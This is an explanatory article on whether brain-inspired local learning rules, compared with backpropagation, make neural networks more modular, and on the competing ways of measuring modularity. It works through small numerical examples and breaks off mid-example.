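# Do brain-inspired learning rules make neural networks more modular, and would that make them easier to interpret?

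## Local learning, gradient descent and three meanings of "modular"

A neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons, that send signals to one another through connections of varying strength. The brain is one, and the artificial networks used in present-day AI are much simpler ones. Both learn by changing the strengths of their connections, but they appear to do so differently. In a brain, a connection (a synapse) changes according to what happens at that synapse: the activity of the two neurons it joins, and perhaps a chemical signal that spreads through a whole region. In most artificial networks, a separate procedure measures the whole network's error, computes how each connection affects that error, and adjusts all the connections together.

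Some researchers suspect that the way a network learns affects whether it divides into separable parts. The brain has areas for vision and areas for language, and some single neurons respond almost exclusively to the angle of an edge or the animal's own position. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) calls the brain modular on this basis, but adds that many other neurons respond to mixtures of variables. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports a widespread view that artificial networks lack modular organisation, because their neurons routinely contribute to several functions at once. If local learning keeps the brain's parts separate, artificial networks that learn in the same way might also divide into parts that people could study one at a time.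 That would help interpretability research, the effort to work out how trained networks produce their outputs.

The contrast proves little by itself, because brains differ from artificial networks in other ways too. Their wiring takes up space and uses energy, they get their data through a moving body, and genes determine part of their structure before learning starts.

### How backpropagation assigns blame

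A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the method. "Hidden" neurons are those that lie between input and output. The input x reaches them through weights w₁ and w₂, so their activities are h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = w₂x. They drive the output through weights v₁ and v₂, so y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂. (Practical networks also pass each neuron's sum through a nonlinear function, without which extra layers would add nothing to what the network can compute.)

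Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1. Then h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 1, and the output is 0. If the target is 1, the error e, the target minus the output, is 1. Each output weight changes in proportion to the error times the activity that came through it. The hidden neurons are harder to correct because they have no target of their own. Backpropagation sends the error back to them through the same weights that carried the signal forward. The first hidden neuron gets an error term of v₁e = 2, so its activity should rise. The second gets v₂e = −1, so its activity should fall. Each of w₁ and w₂ then changes by a small learning rate times its neuron's error term times the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.7, w₂ falls to 0.9, v₁ and v₂ rise to 2.05 and −0.9, and the output rises to 0.625.

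The same method works for larger networks. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the general form, in which a hidden neuron's error term is the sum of the error terms in the layer above, weighted by the connections that lead to them and scaled by the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function. The computation runs backward from the output, layer by layer, and produces the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the error.

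### Why synapses could hardly do the same

The change in w₁ depended on v₁, the strength of a different synapse on the far side of the neuron. A computer can look up v₁, but a synapse has no obvious way to do so. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) explains that the brain would need either a second pathway whose strengths exactly mirrored the forward ones, or a fast flow of information back along each neuron's output fibre. Information does flow back along these fibres, but orders of magnitude more slowly than neural activity. Mirrored pathways are slightly more plausible. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but they are not always present, and the strengths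 in the two directions would still have to come to match.

Locality is a wider problem. Even with perfect feedback wiring, the right change at one synapse depends on the activity of every neuron downstream, while biological synapses seem to change in response to nearby signals. The backward pass also needs the results of the forward pass, so the network has to alternate between the two. Bengio, Lee and colleagues (2015) point out in *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* that a brain would need a precise clock for this. Ororbia (2023) observes in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* that neurons would also have to store their forward activity until the error arrived. Bengio and colleagues add that real neurons communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, which have no well-behaved slope, and that it is unclear where the correct outputs would come from.

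Francis Crick concluded in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* recounts. The objections are much stronger against the idea that the brain runs the procedure literally than against the idea that it gets similar information by other means. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* defends the second idea by citing experiments in people, monkeys, mice and birds. These experiments found neural responses to a mismatch between what the animal expected and what it received, and the responses look much like error signals.

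### The local rules

A local learning rule changes a connection using only the signals available at that connection. Researchers have proposed many such rules. In the table, x is the activity of the sending neuron, h is the activity of the receiving neuron, and w is the weight of the connection between them. A small learning rate multiplies every change.

| Rule | Change in the weight | Source of information about the right answer |
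|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | x·h | none |
| Oja's rule | h·(x − h·w) | none |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | up or down, by the order of spikes | none |
| Feedback alignment | x · (error sent back through fixed random weights) | the output error |
| Contrastive Hebbian | x·h with the answer supplied, minus x·h without it | the difference between two phases |
| Predictive coding | x · (activity of the receiving neuron's error partner) | error neurons in each layer |
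| Forward-Forward | plus x·h on correct examples, minus x·h on false ones | the label "correct" or "false" |

Hebbian learning is based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active together. In the small network above, w₁ and w₂ would both rise, whatever the right answer was. Without a constraint, the weights keep growing, because a stronger weight produces more activity, which strengthens the weight further. An anti-Hebbian rule reverses the sign of the change, so it weakens connections between neurons that are active together. Theorists use it to push neurons toward responding to different things.

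Oja's rule prevents the runaway growth by subtracting a term that increases with the neuron's activity, which holds the overall strength of its incoming weights steady. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe note in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* that a neuron under this rule comes to respond to the direction in which its inputs vary most, their largest principal component. In the small network, w₁ would climb toward 1 and w₂ would stay there, so the two hidden neurons would become duplicates. To take on different roles, the neurons need an additional mechanism, usually competition, in which active neurons inhibit their neighbours.

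Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is the version biologists have measured in living cells. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons that combined this rule with mutual inhibition and reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits.

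Feedback alignment sends the error back to the hidden neurons through fixed random weights instead of mirrored ones. If both random weights equal 1 in the small network, both hidden neurons get an error term of 1, which pushes the second one the wrong way. The output still rises, to 0.24, because the first neuron has more influence on it. The random feedback only has to point within 90 degrees of the true direction. In the experiments of Lillicrap and colleagues, the forward weights gradually adapted to the feedback, so the match improved with training. On handwritten digits, their network reached an error of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

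Contrastive Hebbian learning compares two states of one network. In the free phase, the network receives the input and produces its own output. In the clamped phase, the output neurons are held at the correct values and influence the hidden neurons through feedback connections. The weights follow a Hebbian rule in the clamped phase and an anti-Hebbian rule in the free phase, so the two changes cancel once the output is correct. The rule uses only local activity, but Whittington and Bogacz object that the synapses also need a global signal to mark the current phase, and nobody knows whether the brain has one.

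Predictive coding doesn't need that signal, but it does need extra neurons. Each ordinary neuron is paired with an error neuron, whose activity is the difference between the ordinary neuron's activity and a prediction of it from the neighbouring layer. After the network settles, each weight changes by the product of the activity at one end and the error at the other. The one-to-one pairing is the weak point, because connections in the cortex are more diffuse than that.

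Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward method of 2022 replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses a correct example, such as an image of a digit with its true label, and the other uses a false one, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer still learns by gradient descent, but on its own objective. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes this objective as high "goodness" on correct examples and low goodness on false ones, where goodness is typically the sum of the layer's squared activities, Σh². The layer's estimated probability that an example is correct is σ(Σh² − θ), where θ is a threshold and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The method rescales activity to a standard length before passing it to the next layer; otherwise that layer could separate correct from false examples by length alone and would learn nothing new. *FFR*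 (2026) credits the method with removing weight transport, non-local updates and the wait for a backward pass.

Ororbia sorts such rules by where the signal for change comes from. For modularity, the important difference is between the first three rules in the table and the other four. The first three, Hebbian learning, Oja's rule and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, use no error signal. They respond to which inputs occur together, so any modules they form will follow the statistics of the input, whether or not these match the network's tasks. The other four use some information about the right answer, though in Forward-Forward this is only the example's label, and no error passes between layers. A broadcast reward signal, such as dopamine in the brain, can also make a Hebbian rule respond to success. A claim that "local learning" builds modules could therefore be true of the first group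 but not the second.

The rules also differ in how far they scale. Al Mubasher and Awad find none that matches backpropagation in size, generality and fit with existing hardware. Most of the local methods that do work at scale closely resemble backpropagation. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, plain feedback alignment reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy, while variants that bring back some of the mirrored weights came within about one percentage point of it.

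### Three things that "modular" can mean

Structural modularity means that the network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Functional modularity means that the network divides into parts that each serve a distinct task, so that damage to one part mainly harms that task. Representational modularity, as Dorrell and colleagues define it, means that each neuron depends on at most one underlying variable. Its opposite is an entangled representation, in which single neurons encode several variables at once. Neuroscientists call such neurons mixed-selective.

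A network of eight neurons can show how the three meanings differ. The neurons form two groups of four, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between them. The network receives two numbers, the brightness of a light and the pitch of a tone, and has to output both. If the first group carries brightness and the second carries pitch, the network is modular in all three senses. With the same wiring among the eight neurons, the first group could instead carry brightness plus pitch, and the second brightness minus pitch. The outputs can be as accurate as before, since half the sum of the two signals is the brightness and half their difference is the pitch. But losing the first group would now ruin both outputs, and every neuron would respond to both variables, so the network would be modular only in its structure.

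Now suppose the network has to output the sum and the difference of the two variables instead. With the mixed code, losing the first group removes only the sum, so the network is functionally modular again, although each neuron still carries two variables. With the tidy code, in which each neuron carries one variable, losing either group ruins both outputs. Representational modularity also depends on which variables are listed. If the list had been "sum" and "difference", the mixed code would have counted as the tidy one.

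Something close to the second arrangement occurs in trained networks. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network from two densely connected modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit, and the correct output depended on that digit and on whether the other digit was odd or even, so the modules needed to exchange very little information. Yet they specialised only weakly even with about a tenth of the possible connections between them, and specialisation rose sharply only as the last connections disappeared. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise warns that modules that are separate in the architecture do not necessarily take on meaningful roles.

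In the mixed code, an experimenter could remove a pattern of activity instead of a group of neurons. Removing the pattern in which both groups rise and fall together takes away brightness and leaves pitch intact. The two functions are therefore separable, but along directions that combine the activity of both groups. Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They scored each network for double dissociation, a standard of proof in neurology, in which damage to one part impairs the first function and spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. For one pair of tasks, in a network with a smooth, saturating activation function (tanh), deleting neurons gave a score of 0.00. Deleting directions found by rotating the activity gave 0.37, and a looser class of transformations gave 0.47. A network with a different activation function,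 softplus, scored 0.59 when only neurons were deleted. Functions that seem entangled when tested on single neurons may therefore still be separable along other directions.

### Specialisation, and modules that nobody learned

Modularity depends on how a part connects to the rest of a system, so a part can have a specialised function without being a module. The heart is highly specialised, but its failure stops every other organ, so it would do badly on a test of modularity that deletes parts and counts the damage. Similarly, an artificial neuron may respond only to curves while being connected to every neuron in the next layer. Distance between neurons carries no penalty on a computer, so specialised neurons don't need to sit together. Researchers use these terms loosely. Béna and Goodman, for example, use "specialization" for something close to functional modularity.

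Part of the brain's modularity may also not come from learning. On one account, evolution built separate systems for vision, the behaviour of physical objects, dealings with other people and so on, and each system does its own learning within limits set by the genes. On a second account, the genome builds one general-purpose learning system, and any modules in the adult brain must form during a person's lifetime. The learning rule could shape the inside of each system on either account, but it can explain the brain's large divisions only if something like the second is right.

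Engineers can likewise build modules into an artificial network or wait for training to form them. When Béna and Goodman gave each of two modules its own digit, the modules specialised much more than when both received both digits. Brain development similarly routes signals from the eyes and the ears to different parts of the cortex. With inputs divided like that, a visual area might form under Hebbian learning, gradient descent or almost any other rule that learns at all, so the existence of a visual cortex is weak evidence about how synapses learn. A better test would compare networks that start from the same wiring, receive the same data and differ only in their learning rule.

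## How modularity is measured

Researchers need a measure of modularity to compare two networks that differ only in their learning rule, but they haven't agreed on one. Some measure the connections, some measure the damage caused by removing a part of the network, and some measure the information in each neuron's activity. A network can be modular by one measure and not by another, so two experiments can reach opposite conclusions about the same learning rule just because they use different measures.

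### Connections: Newman's Q

The most widely used score for connections is Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced for networks of every kind, from friendships to the web. It applies to a particular division of a network into groups. An obvious way to score a division is to count the connections that cross between groups. But as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out, that count is lowest when all the neurons are in one group and nothing can cross. A good division has fewer crossing connections than chance would produce. Q is therefore the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there under random wiring:

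Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m), summed over all i and j in the same group

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if a connection joins neurons i and j and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of connections at neuron i, and m is the total number of connections. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of connections between i and j if every neuron keeps its number of connections but is connected to random partners.

Suppose a network has four neurons, with one connection between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, and is divided into those two pairs. Both connections fall inside a group, so the actual share is 1. Each group has half of the connection ends, so a random connection would have a 1/4 chance of falling inside the first pair and a 1/4 chance of falling inside the second. The expected share is therefore 1/2, and Q = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If every neuron is instead connected to every other, the same division puts only two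 of the six connections inside a group. The expected share is still 1/2, so Q = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, which is lower than the score of 0 for keeping all four neurons in a single group. In a network this small, one extra connection can change Q a lot. Joining neurons 2 and 3 in the original network cuts it from 1/2 to 1/6.

Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g for g equal groups, so the maximum for two equal groups is 1/2. Béna and Goodman's two-module networks had every possible connection inside each module and a fraction p of the possible connections between them, which gives Q = (1 − p)/[2(1 + p)]. At p = 0.1, Q is 0.41, about four-fifths of the maximum.

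Usually nobody knows the groups in advance, so a program must search for the division with the highest Q. Finding the exact best division is NP-complete, so programs approximate it. Newman's method puts the differences Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m into a matrix and finds its leading eigenvector, the pattern across the neurons that the matrix stretches most. Neurons with positive values in this pattern form one group, and those with negative values form the other. For the fully connected four, no eigenvalue (the factor by which the matrix stretches a pattern) is above zero, so the method correctly leaves them undivided. When Newman applied it to friendships recorded in a 1970s karate club, it found exactly the two factions the club later split into.

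Q does not measure what the neurons do. Its basic form also leaves out the strength of connections and allows for a connection between any two neurons, although neurons in the same layer of an ordinary layered network never connect to each other.

### Random networks can score well too

Clustering programs always return some division, even for a network with completely random wiring, according to *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. That division can also score surprisingly well, which *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* attributes to chance clumps in the wiring. The search for the best division magnifies the effect of these clumps because it has so many divisions to choose from. For example, a layer of 64 neurons can split into two groups in about nine billion billion ways.

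The best division of any network scores at least 0 and less than 1 (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025, *Modularity and random graphs*). Even random networks can score high. If every neuron has exactly three connections to random partners, the best division almost always scores between 2/3 and 0.8 (results collected in *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane*, 2021). The real networks that Newman examined scored between 0.3 and 0.8. When each neuron in a random network has a large number of connections, d, the score is roughly proportional to 1/√d. Deleting connections at random can therefore raise Q without making the network more organised.

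This matters for comparing learning rules, because some may leave more weights near zero than others. If a researcher ignores the weak connections, the network with fewer strong ones may get a higher modularity score for that reason alone. *When are networks truly modular?* recommends also scoring a randomised copy of the network in which each neuron keeps its number of connections. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence of modules.

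### Normalised cuts and shuffled weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied that kind of check to networks trained by gradient descent. They ignored the sign of each weight and used its size as the strength of the connection. To score a division, they used the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X, rest)/vol(X), summed over the groups X

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the connections that lead out of group X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of each neuron's total connection strength over all the neurons in X. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate. The two separate pairs of neurons have an n-cut of 0, because no connections lead out of either pair. In the fully connected group of four neurons, each neuron has three connections, two of which lead out of its pair, so each pair contributes 2/3 and the n-cut is 4/3. Dividing the n-cut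 by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group, which is 2/3 here.

Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to find good groups of neurons. They began with the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A holds the connection strengths and D holds each neuron's total strength on its diagonal. They then divided each row by that neuron's total. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix with the smallest eigenvalues vary little between strongly connected neurons. Using k of these eigenvectors gives each neuron k coordinates, and neurons from the same cluster are close together. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the points into k groups, usually 12 in these experiments.

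Filan and colleagues call a low n-cut "absolute clusterability". To measure "relative clusterability", they shuffled the weights within each layer and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. The copies have the same weights, so any difference in n-cut must come from how the weights are arranged.

One test used ten networks trained on handwritten digits, each with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 90% of its connections pruned away. When divided into ten clusters, every network was more clustered (had a lower n-cut) than all 320 of its shuffled copies. But the difference was small, and the clusters were far from separate. The n-cut averaged 7.14 for the trained networks and 7.40 for the copies, which means that about 71% of a typical cluster's connection strength led out of it, compared with 74% after shuffling. Dropout, a training method that switches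 off random neurons at each step, widened the gap to 67% compared with 74%.

Six larger networks, which other researchers had trained to recognise ImageNet photographs, were also more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Mid-sized image networks usually failed to beat their shuffled copies unless their training included both dropout and pruning.

Without the comparison to shuffled copies, a lower n-cut can be mistaken for a more clustered arrangement of weights. In small unpruned networks, a penalty designed to promote clusters lowered the average n-cut from 10.0 to 8.9, but the shuffled copies averaged 8.1. The penalty had changed the mix of large and small weights, and their arrangement was less clustered than a random one. In pruned networks, the penalty did beat shuffling, 5.5 against 6.3, but accuracy was about four percentage points lower than without it. *Sparse Competition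 during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* reports a similar loss of accuracy from enforcing clusterable weights.

Filan and colleagues also looked for a link between clusters and separate computations. They placed two digits side by side in one image. In one version of the task, the network had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. In the other version, both halves showed the same digit, and the network had to output that digit. The adding networks had higher relative clusterability, as expected, but not higher absolute clusterability. This gives some support for a link between clusters and function, but only on the relative score.

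The n-cut also has limitations. A few neurons that have lost nearly all their connections to the rest can bring it close to zero, and Filan and colleagues retrained the network when this happened. The results also depend on the number of clusters. With two clusters instead of ten, none of the digit networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

### Gaps between eigenvalues

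*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes a measure of modularity that doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. Each neuron is represented by a vector of the absolute values of its incoming weights, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two neurons is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if they have the same pattern of inputs and 0 if they have no inputs in common. These similarities form a matrix S, which is used to compute a version of the Laplacian, I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of S's row sums.

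Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have identical inputs, neurons 3 and 4 have identical inputs, and the two pairs share no inputs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 1 and 1. The number of modules is the number of eigenvalues near zero, counted up to the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, so here it is two. If the similarity between the pairs rises to 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The largest gap still comes after the second eigenvalue, so the count is still two. At a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.67, 1 and 1. The largest gap now comes after the first, so the count drops to one module. Qian and colleagues used the method on networks that had to learn four unrelated functions, where a modular solution should have four eigenvalues near zero.

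The method uses only the size of each weight, not its sign, so it would treat a neuron that computes brightness plus pitch as identical to one that computes brightness minus pitch. It also compares only the neurons' inputs, so neurons in the same module may send their signals to quite different places.

### Lesion tests

Researchers can find out what part of a network does by removing it and seeing what fails. Béna and Goodman used this method to score specialisation in two-module networks that had to process two digits. After training, they froze the network and trained a single readout to identify each digit from the activity of both modules. Then they silenced one module and measured how much accuracy fell on each digit. A module counts as specialised if silencing it greatly reduces accuracy on one digit but not the other.

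They also used a gentler test called probing, which leaves the network intact. A separate small network learns to name one digit from the activity of one module. Both tests give a value M for each module and digit, and Béna and Goodman rescale it so that chance performance b becomes 0 and perfect performance becomes 1:

M̄ = (M − b)/(1 − b)

A module's specialisation F is its M̄ for one digit minus its M̄ for the other. The network's score is half the absolute difference between the two modules' F values. Suppose a probe of the first module identifies the first digit with 91% accuracy and the second with 19%. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1, and F is 0.8. If the second module shows the reverse, its F is −0.8 and the network scores 0.8. If both modules specialise equally in the same digit, the network scores 0 because their specialisations don't differ.

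A third test compares a module's activity on pairs of examples that share one digit and differ in the other. If the activity stays much the same when only the second digit changes, the module is responding to the first. In all three tests, specialisation rises only when connections are sparsest. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons. Two of its three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, just short of the maximum of 0.5. A network with a Q of 0.35 could show almost no specialisation.

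The later version also varied the task and the size of the modules. When the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialise, because either digit revealed much about the other. When both modules received both digits, specialisation appeared mainly in modules with too few neurons to recognise both. All these networks learned by backpropagation, and Béna and Goodman note that other learning methods could give different results.

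The timing of the measurement also mattered. Specialisation fell as soon as densely connected modules began to exchange signals. A module could also look specialised in the "wrong" digit for a while if that digit appeared first. A single score taken at the end of processing would not show either effect.

Lesion tests have further weaknesses. The researcher has to decide where to cut, so a function that uses neurons from both modules can go undetected. Damaging one part at a time can also mislead, because if two parts can each do a job alone, removing either one does no harm and neither seems responsible. Béna and Goodman cite earlier work that raises the same doubt about double dissociations based on single lesions. Their scores also failed to detect one clear division of labour, in which one module made nearly all the decisions and the other supplied context.

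Probing has the opposite fault: it can find information that the network never uses. Béna and Goodman's task was simple enough that a retrained readout could identify the digits even from a module with random, untrained connections. In the earlier version, they passed each module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, which could carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

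### Learned weight masks

A network's functions might be separated along boundaries that researchers wouldn't think to test. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) therefore use a training procedure to find the boundaries. They argue that groups of neurons are too coarse a unit, because two functions can use the same neurons but different connections.

Their method freezes the weights of a trained network. Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of being kept. The procedure samples masks that keep or delete each weight, runs the masked network on a single subtask, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, so only the weights needed for the subtask should keep a high probability. The final mask keeps every weight with a probability above one half and deletes the rest. It doesn't use partial values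 because rescaling the weights could make the network compute something new.

Two ratios measure how far the masks for two subtasks overlap. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number that appear in either mask. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. If one subtask uses 100 weights and another uses those same 100 plus 280 more, the first ratio is 0.26 and the second is 1. Csordás and colleagues rely more on performance. They delete the weights that one subtask needs and test the network on both. If the network fails at the first subtask but can still do the other, the two use separate weights.

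In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers through the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so the networks had specialised to some degree. In another experiment, networks learned to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The networks learned addition twice, although one set of weights could have served both pairs. Deleting the weights for the first pair cut a layered network's accuracy on that pair to 20% and left accuracy on the second at 94%. In a recurrent network (an LSTM), the figures were 2% and 100%.

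Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where signals enter and leave the network than on how similar the computations are. They also found class-specific weights in image classifiers. When they deleted the weights that only the "airplane" class needed, accuracy fell sharply for airplanes and very little for other classes. The network began to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

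These results count against the simple claim that gradient descent mixes all functions together. But the separation was wasteful, since an engineer would build one module for addition and use it twice. The double-addition task also favoured separation, because the two sums shared no inputs or outputs.

A well-chosen mask can also make a randomly initialised network perform well, because deleting weights is itself a way of training. A mask may therefore reveal a function that the network didn't learn in its original training. Béna and Goodman, who used masks in the earlier version of their work, checked for this and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks. They limited every mask to 5% of the network's weights and scored it by the share of the selected weights that lay in each module.

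### Scores for what single neurons carry

Representational modularity needs a score of another kind, based on activity. Dorrell and colleagues use conditional InfoM, which builds on mutual information, the amount by which knowing a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about a variable. Plain mutual information would be misleading when variables are correlated. If bright lights usually come with high tones, a neuron that responds only to brightness also gives some information about pitch. Dorrell and colleagues therefore measure what the neuron adds about one variable when all the others are already known:

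I(z; sᵢ | the other variables) = I(z; all variables) − I(z; all variables except sᵢ)

Here z is the neuron's activity and sᵢ is one variable. Dividing by the uncertainty that remains in sᵢ once the others are known gives a value C between 0 and 1 for each neuron and variable. For each neuron, they divide its largest C by the sum of its C values. With d variables, the score is

conditional InfoM = (average of largest C / sum of C − 1/d)/(1 − 1/d)

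With two variables, a neuron with C values of 0.8 and 0 has a ratio of 1, and a neuron with C values of 0.4 and 0.4 has a ratio of 0.5. A layer of only the first kind of neuron scores 1, a layer of only the second kind scores 0, and an even mixture scores 0.5.

The score doesn't show whether the layer covers every variable. If all the neurons carried brightness and none carried pitch, the score would still be 1. It also gives a neuron that carries very little information as much weight as one that carries a lot. Someone also has to list the variables, which is hard for a network trained on photographs or text.

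Researchers sometimes use sparsity instead, since it needs no such list. A sparse code is one in which few neurons are active at a time. The standard index comes from *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, in which Patrik Hoyer used it to set in advance how sparse the components of a data set should be. Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, apply it to the activities x of the n neurons in a layer:

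S(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

Here, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the activities' absolute values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For four neurons, the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. Tosato and colleagues average the index over many images.

Multiplying every activity by the same number leaves the index unchanged, which helps when networks differ in overall activity. But *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) notes that it is "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". The pattern (10, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.72, higher than (1, 1, 0, 0), even though all its neurons are active. The score also depends on layer size. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) treats the index as sound but notes that it fails one standard criterion, because repeating a pattern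 changes the score. Two copies of (1, 0, 0, 0) score 0.77 instead of 1, even though the same fraction of neurons is active.

Sparsity is also different from modularity, so a learning rule that produces sparse activity doesn't necessarily produce modules. For example, a network might receive a light that is either dim or bright and a tone that is either low or high, with all four combinations equally common. If each combination has its own neuron, which fires only for that combination, then only one neuron is active at a time and Hoyer's index is 1, the maximum. But every neuron depends equally on brightness and pitch, so conditional InfoM is 0, the minimum. A second network might have just two neurons, one with an activity of 1 for a dim light and 2 for a bright one, and the other with the same activities for low and high tones. Conditional InfoM is then 1, since each neuron carries one variable,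 but both neurons are always active and Hoyer's index never exceeds 0.18.

Another approach is to count the concepts each neuron responds to. Tosato and colleagues average each neuron's activity over all the images in a category and compare it with the average for the other neurons in the layer. Neurons that respond consistently and specifically to the category form its "ensemble", so the number of ensembles that include a neuron is a rough count of its concepts. They found that some neurons belong to several ensembles when the categories look alike. Such a neuron may respond to a single feature that the categories share, in which case the count makes a simple neuron look mixed. The count can also miss mixed neurons. If the four combinations of light and tone are the categories, each neuron in the sparse code responds to one concept, although it depends on two variables.

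### Grouping neurons by their inputs or by their effects

Scoring groups of neurons also requires a definition of what makes two neurons belong together. They might respond to the same things or have the same effect on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call measures based on responses "upstream" and measures based on effects "downstream". They compared two measures of each kind, averaging over many inputs and ignoring the sign of the result.

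| Measure | Type | Quantity averaged over inputs | Neurons i and j are similar if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ) | their activities rise and fall together, or in opposition |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | ∂hᵢ/∂x · ∂hⱼ/∂x | small changes in the same inputs affect both |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | ∂y/∂hᵢ · ∂y/∂hⱼ | changes in either one affect the same outputs |
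| Loss Hessian | downstream | ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ | the effect of one on the error depends on the other |

Here h is a neuron's activity, x is the input, y is the output and L is the error. Lange and colleagues computed each measure with and without rescaling, treated the similarities as connection strengths, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

An example with four neurons shows how the two types can disagree. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to brightness, and neurons 3 and 4 respond to pitch. Neurons 1 and 3 drive one output, and neurons 2 and 4 drive another. Grouping the neurons by their responses gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while grouping them by their effects gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each grouping has a Q of 1/2 when scored on its own similarities. But the response groups have a Q of −1/2 when scored on the effect similarities, because every strong link is between neurons in different groups.

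Lange and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks. Measures of the same type usually grouped the same neurons together, but upstream and downstream measures produced very different groups. Training narrowed the difference only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, while the upstream measures agreed with each other only after training. A learning rule could therefore sort neurons neatly by what they respond to without sorting them by what they do. But the networks were small, the task was simple, and recognising digits may not have a modular solution.

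The same experiments showed that a rise in Q can be misleading. Dropout raised Q more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed. Dropout had made the neurons within each group nearly identical, perhaps because the network could then still work when some of them were switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain why Filan and colleagues found tighter clusters after dropout. Redundant neurons make a group easier to detect without making its function more distinct, and removing any one of them would do little damage.

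## The view that local learning builds modules

Supporters of this view argue that local learning divides a network into modules through a feedback loop. Neurons that receive the same input fire together, a Hebbian rule strengthens the connections between them, and the stronger connections make them fire together more often. Gradient descent lacks this loop because it strengthens a connection only when that lowers the error, whether or not the two neurons tend to fire together.

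Four neurons are enough to show the loop. They all connect to one another with a strength of 0.5. One stimulus makes neurons 1 and 2 fire, another makes neurons 3 and 4 fire, and the two stimuli alternate. After each stimulus, every connection changes by

Δw = 0.1 · (hᵢ − 0.5)(hⱼ − 0.5)

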